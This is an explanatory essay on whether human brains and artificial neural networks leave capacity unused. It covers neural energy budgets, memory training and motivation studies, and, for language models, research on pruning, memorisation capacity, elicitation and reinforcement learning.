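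A few medical cases seem to suggest that people have idle brain tissue, but they can be explained in other ways. In 1980 the journal Science described a Sheffield University student, examined by John Lorber, who had an IQ of 126 and a mathematics degree although fluid in his skull had left him with very little visible cortex. Reviewers replied that the scans showed compressed tissue, not missing tissue. Surgeons also sometimes remove or disconnect half of a child's brain to stop severe epilepsy. Many of these children learn to walk and talk, though they usually have a weak hand and lose half of their field of vision. Their recovery shows how much the remaining half can learn to take over, which is evidence of untrained skill but not that the other half would have been idle in a healthy child.

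### Why most neurons are quiet

At any given moment, though, most neurons in a healthy brain are quiet. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, used the brain's energy supply to estimate how many could be busy at once. Cells pay for their activity with molecules of ATP, which carry energy. After housekeeping and the cost of keeping cells ready to fire, the human cortex has about 3.9 × 10²⁰ of these molecules a minute left for spikes. Each spike costs about 2.2 × 10⁹ molecules, and the cortex has about 1.9 × 10¹⁰ neurons, so the average neuron can fire

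3.9 × 10²⁰ / (60 × 2.2 × 10⁹ × 1.9 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 0.16 times per second

If a strong signal means ten spikes in a fifth of a second, the available energy lets one neuron in 312 signal strongly at a time, and only if all the others are silent. This averages 0.16 spikes per second per neuron. Electrodes usually record higher rates, but they detect neurons by their spikes and so tend to miss neurons that rarely fire.

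According to *Synaptic E-I Balance Underlies Efficient Neural Coding*, this estimate is wrong because it relies on the energy used per spike in cold-blooded animals, and warm-blooded animals use much less. Correcting this has a limited effect, because sending the pulse along the cell accounts for only about two-fifths of the energy Lennie assigns to each spike. The neurons that receive the signal use most of the rest. Even if the pulse used no energy, only about one neuron in 190 could fire strongly at once.

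Other estimates are higher. When Lennie chose extreme values that all lowered the energy used per spike or raised the energy available, the average rate rose to 0.94 spikes per second, enough for one neuron in 53 to be active at once. *Exploiting neuro-inspired dynamic sparsity for energy-efficient intelligent perception* puts the average for the whole brain at about one spike per second, which gives nearly the same share. Attwell and Laughlin (2001) predicted in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* that up to 15% of neurons would be active at the same time. The true share is uncertain, but in all these estimates most neurons are quiet at any given moment.

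Quiet neurons aren't wasted, because the pattern of active and silent cells carries the information. Suppose 100 neurons represent things by which of them are active. Keeping a neuron ready takes one unit of energy, and making it fire strongly takes another 100, which is roughly Lennie's ratio.

| Active neurons | Possible patterns | Information | Bits per 1,000 units of energy |
|---|---|---|---|
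| 1 | 100 | 6.6 bits | 33 |
| 3 | 161,700 | 17 bits | 43 |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 44 bits | 40 |
| 50 | 10²⁹ | 96 bits | 19 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 bits | 0 |

If all 100 neurons fire, only one pattern is possible, so it conveys no information. (In a real brain, uncontrolled firing on a large scale is an epileptic seizure.) Having half the neurons fire allows the most patterns, but having three or four fire gives the most information per unit of energy. Lennie cites an analysis by Levy and Baxter that puts the most efficient share of active neurons at about 3% when spikes use this much energy. Neuroscientists call representing things with so few active neurons sparse coding. It suits the brain's limited energy supply, although *The Relationship between Sparseness and Energy Consumption of Neural Networks* cautions that nobody has yet confirmed it as the general rule in the cortex.

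The brain's limited energy supply also supports a more general objection to the capacity claim, the trade-off reply. Capacity that looks unused may serve some purpose, so improving one ability may weaken another. Lennie applies this idea to attention. If 3% of the neurons in each active region fired strongly, the brain would have enough energy for only about a tenth of the cortex to be active at once. It therefore has to direct energy to the regions the current task needs. A driver may stop hearing the radio at a difficult junction because the brain is using that energy to deal with the traffic.

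This calculation shows that the brain has to limit its activity, but not that the current limit is the best possible. Ten times as many spikes would slightly more than double the cortex's energy use, which is normally about 9% of the body's total. Our ancestors might have struggled to find that much extra food, but most people today could. Making the extra spikes useful would be harder, since more activity does not automatically mean more or better thought.

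### How much a brain can store

Neurons keep what they have learned mainly in their synapses, the junctions where one cell passes signals to another. In 2015 Thomas Bartol, Terrence Sejnowski and colleagues measured synapses in a tiny piece of a rat's hippocampus, a region important for memory, and estimated that they came in about 26 distinguishable sizes. A synapse with 26 possible strengths can store log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. Lennie gives the human cortex a volume of about 475,000 cubic millimetres, with 700 million synapses in each. If human synapses are like the rat's, the cortex can hold

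475,000 × 700,000,000 × 4.7 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁵ bits

That is about 200 terabytes. People can be shown to remember far less. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer used experiments on memory for text, pictures and other material to estimate that people retain about two bits per second, which adds up to roughly a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, by late adulthood. Even if people permanently stored all 10 bits per second that their behaviour carries, 80 years of waking life would add up to only about two gigabytes.

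Landauer did not count what the brain must store to see, walk or pronounce a word, so his estimate does not show that people use less than a millionth of their memory. Individual synapses are also unreliable, so a brain has to spread each memory over many of them, and memories that share synapses can interfere with one another. Nobody knows how much of the 200 terabytes would be left for facts and events after allowing for all this.

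Storage space does not seem to limit human memory in practice. In a 1973 study, Lionel Standing showed volunteers 10,000 pictures over several days, then showed them pairs of one old and one new picture and asked which they had seen before. They were right about 83% of the time, which means they remembered about 6,600 of the pictures if they guessed on the rest. Someone who can't recall a neighbour's name probably didn't learn it well or can't retrieve it, rather than lacking room to store it.

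Forgetting may even be useful. In 1991 John Anderson and Lael Schooler compared how memories fade with how often words recur in newspaper headlines, speech to children and email. The longer a word had been absent, the less likely it was to return, and the decline followed much the same curve as human forgetting. A memory that worked this way would make the information a person was most likely to need the easiest to recall. The match doesn't prove that forgetting evolved for that purpose, and people still forget things they are about to need, such as material for an exam the next day.

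### What memory training adds

The most direct way to look for untrained skill is to train someone. In *Skill and Working Memory*, Chase and Ericsson (1982) worked with a volunteer, SF, who was a good long-distance runner. An experimenter read out digits at one per second, and SF repeated them in order. He started with an average span of seven digits. On the fourth day he said he had reached his limit.

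The next day his span jumped above ten digits, because he had begun to treat groups of digits as running times. He remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. He used dates and ages for digits that didn't work as times, and arranged the groups in a hierarchy so he could recall them in order. After 264 sessions over two years, his best span was 82 digits.

SF's short-term memory was no larger than before. His span for letters did not improve, and he still handled digits in groups of three or four. When he recited the alphabet for 20 seconds before recalling a list, he lost only the last few digits, so the others must already have been in long-term memory. In an early test with digits that could not be read as running times, his span fell by about 20%.

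Another runner, Dario Donatelli, learned SF's system and reached a span of 104 digits after about 800 hours of practice. He then hardly practised for some 30 years. When researchers tested him again, his span had fallen to ten digits on the first day, but it rose to 19 over the next three days.

People who know nothing about running can make similar gains with the method of loci, an ancient technique. They imagine a familiar route and place a vivid image of each item at a landmark along it, then mentally retrace the route to recall the list. Feng Wang, a world memory champion, recalled 300 digits in competition after hearing them at one per second. *Memory skills mediating superior memory in a world class memorist* describes how he recalled 200 digits in the laboratory.

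Memory champions might have unusual brains, so Martin Dresler and colleagues tested whether novices could learn the champions' technique, the method of loci. *Memorization tool bulks up brain's internal connections, scientists say* (Goldman, 2017) describes their experiments. Seventeen memory athletes recalled nearly 71 of 72 words on average, compared with about 40 for untrained people. The researchers divided 51 novices into three groups. One practised the method of loci daily for six weeks, another practised keeping track of several items in working memory, and the third did not train.

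| Group | Words recalled after 20 minutes | Words recalled after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Method of loci | 62 | 56 |
| Working-memory training | 42 | 30 |
| No training | 36 | 27 |

These figures, from Technology Networks' *Sherlock's Mind Palace Technique Explains "Memory Athletes'" Incredible Recall*, show an advantage of 20 to 26 words in the first test and a larger one a day later. The advantage remained after four months. The trained group had recalled only 26 words before the course, but comparing its scores before and after could exaggerate the benefit of training, since people may also improve by taking the test again.

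The researchers told only the trained novices to use the method in the final test. A reviewer of *Method of loci training yields unique prefrontal representations*, a later analysis of the same experiments, pointed out that this makes it hard to separate the effects of the training from those of the instruction. If a short explanation would have produced much of the gain, the novices had more unused ability before training than six weeks of practice would suggest.

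The wider evidence for the method is encouraging but poor. In *The method of loci in the context of psychological research*, Ondřej (2025) combined experiments that compared it with simple repetition and found that it improved immediate recall in order by 0.88 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, about 81% of people using the method would do better than the average person who repeats the list. Ondřej rated the evidence as low to very low quality, mainly because of weaknesses in how researchers ran the experiments.

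Dresler's explanation, in Discover's *You Can Become a Memory Champion, Too*, is that human memory evolved to deal with concrete things such as where to find food, not with abstract information such as numbers. The method turns a task people do badly into one they do well. On that account, the novices already had a strong memory for places but had never thought of using it for lists.

### Whether the gains spread

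Such a skill helps little with anything else. The athletes in Dresler's study said their talent did not carry over into daily life, and they lost their car keys as often as anyone. The group that trained working memory did not improve on the word lists. In *Mnemonic-trained brain tuning to a regular odd-even pattern subserves digit memory*, children who spent 22 days practising a technique for memorising digits improved their short-term memory, but the gain generalised only to a limited extent.

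Some evidence, though, suggests that memory training might improve attention in general. The Association for Psychological Science's *Extreme Memory* reports a test in which people judged whether sums were correct while remembering the middle digit of each one. Memory athletes got six or seven of seven trials right, while college students got two. But people with excellent attention may be more likely to become memory athletes, and the athletes could also have used their techniques on the digits.

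Companies that sell brain-training programs promise broader benefits, but independent researchers have mostly failed to find them. In 2010 Adrian Owen and colleagues reported a six-week online experiment with 11,430 people, who got better at the tasks they practised but not at other tasks, even closely related ones. In 2016 Daniel Simons and colleagues reviewed the evidence that companies cited for their programs. They found extensive evidence of improvement on the trained tasks, less evidence for similar tasks, and little for distant tasks or everyday life. The large trial of speed training in older people also found no change in reasoning or memory.

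Schooling has a wider effect. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined studies of more than 600,000 people, including some that compared people schooled before and after a government raised the school-leaving age. An additional year of education raised intelligence scores by about one to five points. Part of this gain may come from practice at the kinds of thinking the tests require. But a year of school takes more than a thousand hours and covers many subjects, so it is not surprising that it has more effect than a few weeks of computer games.

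Learning can also weaken other mental abilities. Trainee taxi drivers in London spend years memorising about 25,000 streets. Eleanor Maguire and Katherine Woollett followed a group of trainees and found that the back of the hippocampus grew in those who qualified. The qualified drivers knew London better than the others, but were worse at redrawing a complicated figure from memory after a delay. This is one of the clearest signs of a trade-off in human learning, although the loss was small and specific. Learning a language or an instrument takes time, but most people who do it show no obvious loss in other abilities.

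### Savants, brain stimulation and total recall

Savants have an outstanding skill alongside a serious disability. Kim Peek, who inspired the film *Rain Man*, knew thousands of books by heart but needed help getting dressed. The neuroscientist Allan Snyder thinks that everyone's brain handles raw detail much as a savant's does, but that most people can't access the detail because their brains turn it into concepts. If so, ordinary people have savant skills they can't use. Some dementia patients seem to fit this idea, since they first become skilled at painting after the disease has damaged the front of the brain.

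In 2006 Snyder and colleagues tried to produce the effect in 12 healthy volunteers. They used magnetic pulses to suppress activity in part of the left temporal lobe, then briefly showed the volunteers large groups of dots and asked them to guess the number. Ten of the 12 guessed more accurately just after the pulses. In 2012 Richard Chi and Snyder passed a weak electric current through volunteers' heads while the volunteers tried to join nine dots with four straight lines. Nobody had solved the puzzle before the stimulation, but more than 40% solved it afterwards.

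These results may not be reliable. The groups were small, and when Jared Horvath and colleagues reviewed single sessions of this kind of electrical stimulation in 2015, they found no reliable effect on healthy people's thinking. Savants are also weak evidence that everyone has a hidden talent, since many practise their skill intensely for years.

Brain stimulation that improves one ability can impair another. In 2013 Teresa Iuculano and Roi Cohen Kadosh had volunteers learn invented digits over six days while a current ran through their heads. Stimulating an area towards the back of the brain helped people learn the digits but made their use of them less automatic. Stimulating an area at the front had the opposite effects. The experiment supports the trade-off reply, but it had only 19 participants and doesn't settle how common such impairments are.

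A few people can say what they did on almost any date since childhood, an ability known as highly superior autobiographical memory. Jill Price, the first to be studied closely, called the constant stream of memories exhausting and a burden. She also had trouble memorising lessons at school. In 2012 Aurora LePort and colleagues tested 11 people with the ability, who did no better than others on most standard memory tests. Many of them had obsessive habits. A year later, Lawrence Patihis and colleagues found that such people were as easy to mislead into false memories as anyone else.

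It isn't clear that the memory causes these problems, because people who go over their past obsessively may remember it better as a result. Either way, the condition doesn't support the idea that a brain has a general memory limit that someone could switch off.

### Paying people to try harder

Effort that people hold back should be the easiest unused capacity to tap, because a reward might be enough to bring it out. In 2011 Angela Duckworth and colleagues combined earlier experiments on rewards and intelligence tests, and reported that rewards raised scores by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, or about 9.6 IQ points. According to Innovations Report's *Penn Research Demonstrates Motivation Plays a Critical Role*, the gain was about four points for people who started above average and nearly 15 for those who started below.

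Some of the largest effects behind that result came from Stephen Breuning, a psychologist whom an official investigation in 1987 found to have fabricated results in other work. Retraction Watch's *IQ study retracted in fallout from decades-old misconduct report* (2025) describes how a journal retracted the Breuning paper that Duckworth and colleagues had used, and how they then retracted their own. RIOT IQ's *The impact of motivation on IQ*, by the psychologist who had alerted the journal, gives the average without Breuning's data. A further correction allows for publication bias, the tendency of studies that find an effect to be published more often than those that don't.

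| Version of the estimate | Standard deviations | IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| As published in 2011 | 0.64 | 9.6 |
| Without Breuning's data | 0.47 | 7 |
| Also corrected for publication bias | 0.16 | 2.4 |

The last estimate is so uncertain that the true effect could be zero. Newer experiments also suggest a small effect. In *A moderate financial incentive can increase effort*, 99 adults took intelligence tests with and without the prospect of payment. They reported trying harder when they could earn money, but their scores did not reliably rise.

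Bates (2025), in *Is trying harder enough*, argues that earlier researchers misjudged effort because they asked about it after the test, when people who feel they have done well may conclude that they tried hard. In one experiment, scores were related to effort ratings made after the test but not to the same people's ratings of how hard they intended to try. Bates then gave 500 adults a test of spatial reasoning and offered half of them £2 for improving on a second one. The offer increased their intended effort, but the estimated effect of that effort on their scores was close to zero.

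PsyPost's *Trying harder on an intelligence test does not actually improve your score* (2026) also reports a third experiment, with more than 1,200 adults. An increase of one standard deviation in effort raised scores by an estimated 0.27 standard deviations, with a plausible range from −0.07 to 0.62. Bates counts this as further evidence against any effect. But the range includes both no effect and a substantial benefit, so the experiment does not rule out a benefit.

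The volunteers may also have had little effort left to give. In the £2 experiment, they rated their effort on the first test at about 21 out of 25, before they were offered a bonus. Unused effort should be easier to find in students who don't care about a test. In 2019 Uri Gneezy, John List and colleagues gave teenagers a short mathematics test. Just before it started, they handed some American students $25 and said they would take back a dollar for every question not answered correctly. These students scored higher than classmates who got no money. A similar offer made no difference in Shanghai, where students were probably trying hard already.

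### Fatigue and rest

People also do less than they can because they get tired, though the effect on a single test is usually small. Hans Henrik Sievertsen, Francesca Gino and Marco Piovesan examined about two million test results from Danish schools, where the timetable determined when each class took its test. Scores fell by about 0.9% of a standard deviation for every hour later in the day, and a break of 20 to 30 minutes raised them by about 1.7% of a standard deviation. On an IQ scale, those changes would be about an eighth and a quarter of a point.

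Long periods of concentrated work are harder to sustain. In 1993 Ericsson, Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer found that the best violin students at a Berlin academy practised alone for about three and a half hours a day, less than a quarter of their waking time. They practised in sessions of less than an hour and a half and often took naps. The study only recorded what successful students did and did not test what would happen if they practised for six hours, so it does not establish the natural limit of about four hours that many people have inferred from it.

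The brain's total energy use hardly changes with ordinary mental activity, so a tired brain has not simply run out of fuel. In 2022 Antonius Wiehler, Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues had volunteers do either easy or demanding mental tasks for more than six hours. Those who did the demanding tasks had higher levels of glutamate, a chemical that neurons use for signalling, in part of the front of the brain. They also became more inclined to choose small, quick rewards that took little effort. The researchers suggest that glutamate builds up during hard thinking and makes further mental control harder, so the brain needs rest to clear it. Other psychologists think fatigue is more like a signal that something else may be a better use of one's time, in which case a tired person could often continue if the work mattered enough.

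Cutting down on sleep is a poor way to recover the lost hours. Hans Van Dongen and colleagues limited healthy adults to four or six hours in bed a night for two weeks. The participants' attention and working memory steadily declined, in some cases to the level of people who had not slept for two nights. They felt only slightly sleepy and were largely unaware of the decline. Someone who went from eight hours of sleep to six would gain two waking hours a day but do worse in the other sixteen.

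### How much is there to gain?

The table gives rough estimates of what a healthy adult could gain from each kind of unused capacity. The schooling figure, however, comes mostly from children and teenagers.

| Source of gain | Likely size |
|---|---|
| Idle tissue | Close to none |
| Training in one narrow memory task | From 1.5 times to about 12 times the usual performance |
| An extra year of schooling | 1 to 5 IQ points |
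| More effort on a test, if already willing | 0 to 3 IQ points |
| Better-timed breaks | A fraction of an IQ point |

Gains from memory training vary widely. Dresler's novices recalled about one and a half times as many words as the group with other training, while SF went from recalling seven digits to 82, about twelve times as many. Few tasks have as much room for improvement as recalling digits, because people normally remember them so badly. Nobody could read twelve times as fast with full understanding, and a trained runner does not run twelve times as fast as an untrained one.

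People therefore clearly leave a great deal of capacity unused only in the sense that they could learn many skills they never train, and the main limit on learning them is time. The woman who never studied Portuguese would need roughly 600 to 750 hours of classes to learn it well, judging by the American government's courses for its diplomats. An hour a day for 50 years is 18,250 hours, enough for 24 to 30 such courses if she forgot none of the languages and got no faster at learning them. She could have chosen any of several thousand languages, the violin or organic chemistry, but the hours she used for one would not have been available for the others.

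## Do artificial neural networks leave capacity unused?

A researcher can delete part of an artificial network, test what remains, and put the part back, which nobody can do with a brain. This makes idle parts, spare storage and hidden ability much easier to look for in artificial networks than in people.

### Deleting weights

Pruning a network means permanently setting some of its weights to zero. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) describes the simplest method, in which engineers rank the weights by size, remove the smallest, and train the rest a little longer to repair the damage. But a small weight may carry a strong signal, so a popular method called Wanda multiplies each weight's size by the usual strength of its input. Wanda would remove a weight of 0.5 with an input of 1, which scores 0.5, before a weight of 0.1 with an input of 20, which scores 2.

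*Motivating Next-Gen Accelerators with Flexible (N:M) Activation Sparsity* (2025) reports results for Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model with seven billion weights, on four tests of reading and common sense. The researchers either permanently deleted weights or set some of the network's internal signals to zero, choosing which signals anew for each input.

| Share removed | Fall in score, weights deleted | Fall in score, signals silenced |
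|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.7% | None |
| 50% | 11% | 2% |
| 70% | 43% | 20% |
| 90% | 43% | 43% |

After a 43% fall, the model does little better than guessing. Deleting half the weights did almost five times as much harm as silencing half the signals, probably because a weight that does nothing for one sentence may be needed for the next. The network resembles a brain in this way, since a brain's quiet neurons are not idle either.

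Models that reason at length tolerate light pruning too. In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling* (2026), reasoning models with 10% or 20% of their weights removed often matched or beat the originals.

Heavier pruning can make a reasoning model fail to stop, even after it has found the right answer. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, pruned a seven-billion-weight reasoning model and retested it on mathematics problems that the full model had solved. With half its weights removed, it still solved 92% of them, and with 60% removed it solved 78%. Wrong answers hardly increased, and most of the extra failures were chains of thought that never ended, which rose from 4% to 17% of attempts. About two-fifths of these endless chains already contained the right answer, typically in the first 13% of the text, but the model kept repeating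 itself until it ran out of tokens. More attempts succeeded when the researchers pushed the network's internal activity towards the pattern that normally precedes stopping, which shows that the pruned model had kept some ability it was no longer using successfully.

A good score after pruning doesn't prove that the missing parts were idle, since the test may not cover what they did. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), researchers removed attention heads, the parts of a layer that fetch information from earlier words. They chose heads that seemed redundant on a language test. The models' scores on that test held steady or improved, but the models could recite far fewer passages from their training text.

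### Removing whole layers

Engineers can also remove an entire layer and feed the previous layer's output straight into the next one. This can work because each layer usually makes a limited change to a list of numbers that passes through the whole network. A common method compares the list before and after each layer and removes the layers that change its direction least.

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of the layers from several models and then retrained them on answers that the full models had written. Llama-3.1-8B kept about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63% on tasks where it had to write out a solution or a program. On GSM8K, a test of school word problems, its score fell from 79.3% to 0.9%. Retraining aimed at that test brought the score back to only 51.5%.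 Removing even one of certain middle layers made the model fail at sums such as (7 + 5) − 6.

The retraining was small, and a laboratory with more computing power might restore more of what was lost. But the experiment shows that a multiple-choice test can easily make a layer look useless. A model can pick the right answer from a list by scoring it only slightly higher than the others, while one mistake in a long calculation can make the result wrong.

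The best evidence that language models waste layers comes from tracing what each layer does. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that the second half of a model's layers does not build on intermediate results from earlier layers, and that models don't use more of their depth on harder problems. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found the same under-use in models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. The later layers still do something, perhaps making small adjustments to the prediction of the next word, but a better design might use them for more reasoning.

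A network's design affects how useful its layers are. In the 80-layer models of *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026), the shallow layers after the first few were the most redundant and the deep ones mattered most. Changing how the network rescales its signals between layers made the shallow layers more useful. This is unused potential in the sense that engineers could build a better network of the same size, not that a finished network has capacity in reserve.

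Some networks leave most of their weights out of each calculation by design. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and each token goes through only a few. OLMoE, for example, has 64 experts per layer and uses eight per token. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) reports that removing seven of those eight from any one of the early and middle layers tested did little harm on average. The model's error rose by less than 0.083 nats, which means the probability it gave to the correct next token fell by less than about 8%. In the last layer, the same removal cut that probability by about 35%. The experiment changed one layer at a time, so it doesn't show that a model could lose seven experts in every layer at once.

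### Whether longer training uses up the slack

Networks trained on more data may have less unused capacity. Llama 2 learned from about two trillion tokens and Qwen2.5 from about 18 trillion. Deleting 20% of the weights lowered Llama 2's score by 0.7% and that of a similarly sized Qwen2.5 model by 3.4%. *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that the older OPT-30B maintained its performance until it had lost 50 to 60% of its weights, while newer models such as Llama-3.2-3B declined sooner. But OPT-30B is ten times larger than Llama-3.2-3B, so size may explain the difference.

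Cleaner tests follow a single model through its training. Many use quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, for example three instead of 16. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) found that quantization did more damage to models trained on more data, possibly because their weights held finer detail. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) disputes this explanation. In its experiments, the damage jumped when engineers reduced the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. Engineers normally reduce it near the end of training, regardless of the amount of data.

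The evidence on whether more training makes individual layers matter more is also mixed. Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, skipped one layer at a time at five points in each model's training and counted how often the predicted next token changed. The average effect rose during training in eight of 11 combinations of model and type of text. For a one-billion-weight model on general text, it rose from 24.3% to 26.7% of predictions, but for the seven-billion-weight model from the same family, it fell from 14.6% to 13.1%.

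### What redundant weights are good for

Even if a network works nearly as well without a fifth of its weights, a smaller network trained from the start might not have matched it. *Small LLMs* (2026) compares a large model that researchers trained, pruned and retrained with a model of the same final size that they trained from scratch on the 50 billion tokens used for the retraining. The pruned model did better. Part of its lead may come from the 200 billion other tokens it had already learned from, but its extra weights may also have helped training find a good solution.

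Redundancy can also protect a network from damage. In *Don't Drop Dropout* (2026), researchers randomly switched layers off during training, so the network had to learn to work without any particular one. With the best settings, its error stayed within about 0.5% of an ordinary network's, and some versions became more accurate. The redundant parts of such a network help it keep working if others fail, so pruning them would save money but would not reveal any hidden ability.

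### How many bits a weight can hold

To measure a network's storage, researchers need data that it can't work out from general rules. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random sequences of 64 tokens, drawing each token from a vocabulary of 2,048. One token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so *N* sequences contain

*N* × 64 × 11 = 704*N* bits

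After training, the researchers calculated how many bits it would take to write down the data with the model's help. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of 1/2 every time, each token takes one bit and the 64-token sequence takes 64 bits. The model has then memorised the other 640 bits.

As the researchers added sequences, the total that each model memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. For a model with eight billion weights, that would give

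8 billion × 3.6 = 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes

This is a large extrapolation, since the models trained on random data had at most 20 million weights. The smallest version of Llama 3 has about 8 billion weights and learned from 15 trillion tokens. If English carries about one bit per character, as Shannon estimated, its training text contained roughly 60 trillion bits, about 2,000 times what the model could store. It could keep only a tiny part of the text word for word and had to rely on patterns that many texts share. Morris and colleagues found that small models trained on real text memorised individual passages until they ran out of capacity, then began to generalise. So a language model is unlikely to have much unused capacity, whereas people can be shown to remember only a tiny fraction of what their synapses might hold.

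The figure of 3.6 bits depends on the task and the training. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method with random labels and got about 0.8 bits per weight. In earlier experiments with invented biographies, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found that models stored about two bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only one when it appeared 100 times. A model could therefore learn more without added weights if most facts appeared rarely in its training, and this spare capacity is the closest match to a person's untrained skill.

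Most of the computer memory that holds the weights is not used for storage in this sense. When Morris and colleagues doubled the precision of the weights from 16 bits to 32, capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. Quantization takes advantage of this to make models cheaper to run, but it doesn't make them more capable.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* that earlier researchers underestimated capacity because they stopped training too soon and tuned their settings poorly. They showed small networks each fact up to 40,000 times. The number of random facts that a one-layer network could learn perfectly grew exponentially with its width (the length of the list of numbers that passes through it). But this comparison leaves out the table in which the network keeps a separate list of numbers for every person, place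 or relation, and that table grew with the number of facts. Since no weight can hold more bits than the computer uses to store it, most of the facts must have been in the table. The study is good evidence that longer training uses more of a network's capacity, but it doesn't show that a few weights can store almost anything.

### Getting more out of a finished model

Elicitation means drawing out ability that a model already has but doesn't show. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to their prompts, and an OpenAI model solved four times as many math problems from GSM8K. Current models reason in steps without being told to, so they already have most of that gain.

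A single word can help even a model that has had no training in reasoning. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the small model Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 problems from AIME, a contest for American secondary-school students. They forced it to begin every answer with "Alright", because a version with more training always did so. The word contains no mathematics, so any improvement must come from ability the model already had.

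Raising the limit on reasoning tokens can help much more. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, found that many small reasoning models failed because they reached their token limit before they answered. Yang selected problems on which such models did worse than versions with more training, then raised the models' limit from 4,000 tokens to 64,000. This selection exaggerates the typical benefit because it favours cases where the model had run out of tokens.

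Agents can also use a library of skills or train further by trial and error. *ReSkill* (2026) compares these approaches on simulated household tasks, such as finding an object and putting it somewhere else. The table adds two results from 2025. OpenAI gave its o4-mini model a Python interpreter, and Yiping Wang and colleagues trained a small model repeatedly on a single mathematics problem.

| Change | Model and test | Before | After |
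|---|---|---|---|
| Request to think step by step | OpenAI model from 2022, GSM8K | 10% | 41% |
| "Alright" as the first word | Qwen3-4B-Base, AIME | 10% | 13% |
| Python interpreter | o4-mini, AIME 2025 | 93% | 99.5% |
| 16 times as many tokens | Small reasoning models, selected problems | 44% | 80% |
| Library of skills | Qwen3-4B, household tasks | 35% | 57.5% |
| Training by trial and error | Qwen3-4B, household tasks | 35% | 75% |
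| Training on one problem | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 36% | 74% |

The prompts and the extra tokens are the clearest evidence of unused ability, because they don't change the weights or add information. The ability they reveal is like what a student could do with more effort. The interpreter is a mixed case, since it does arithmetic that the model might get wrong, but the model still has to write the right program. A model can't learn a whole field of mathematics from one problem, so most of the gain from training on one problem must also come from ability the model already had. Part of that gain comes only from learning to format answers so that the marking program accepts them.

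### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

The trial-and-error training in the table is reinforcement learning (RL). The model makes several attempts at a problem, a program marks the final answers, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches a language model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve.

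The main measure in the dispute is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^k

On a hypothetical test with two problems, a model solves the first on 10% of attempts and the second on 2% before RL. After RL, it solves the first on 60% of attempts and never solves the second.

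| Attempts per problem | Pass@k before RL | Pass@k after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 30% |
| 10 | 42% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

Reinforcement learning has made the model five times as good on a single attempt, but the original model can solve more problems if it has enough attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On one mathematics test, the original version of a 32-billion-weight model outscored the RL-trained version by about nine percentage points when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another experiment, RL raised success on a single attempt from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts. Lucky guesses could inflate such results, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to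 the hardest school problems the models had solved. The original model had produced at least one valid argument for 24 of 25 problems.

Later studies of small models mostly agree. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), RL enabled a model to solve 29 problems that it had got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token. The original model also solved all 29 within 64 attempts when the researchers let it vary its answers.

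Yang compared 20 models before and after RL, and counted a problem as newly solved only if the earlier version had finished eight attempts and got them all wrong. Such problems added at most 2.1 percentage points to any score. This test can overstate what RL added, since a model that fails eight times might still succeed with more attempts. Of 144 physics problems that only the RL versions had solved, 3.5% held up when Yang repeated the attempts or read the solutions.

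The study by Zhang and colleagues shows that RL may need to change few of a model's choices. They let Qwen3-4B-Base write the answers but substituted the RL version's preferred token wherever the two models favoured different ones. These substitutions affected about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement. The percentage of tokens replaced doesn't measure how much RL taught the model, because choosing those tokens may take a lot of skill. Similarly, a chess beginner who let a grandmaster choose one move in 25 might play much better, but those moves would still depend on the grandmaster's skill.

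A weakness of RL explains many of these results. If every attempt at a problem fails, the marking program gives them all the same score and the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has less than a 1% chance of succeeding in a group of eight attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) addresses this by putting problems in a suitable order and adding some guidance from a teacher, and reports that models then exceed their original ability. But some of the new ability may come from the teacher, since Yue and colleagues had already found that a small model can learn to solve new problems by copying a stronger model's reasoning.

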